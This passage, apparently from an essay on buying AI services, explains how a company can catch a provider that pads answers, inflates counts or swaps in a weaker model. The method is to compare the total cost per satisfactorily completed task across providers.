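This trick stops working if customers instead compare the total bill for the same work. A company could send a few hundred identical tasks to two providers and compare what each charged per satisfactorily completed task. A provider that padded its answers or inflated its counts would look expensive, and one that swapped in a weaker model would complete fewer tasks. The comparison wouldn't show which of these had happened, but the company could still switch providers.
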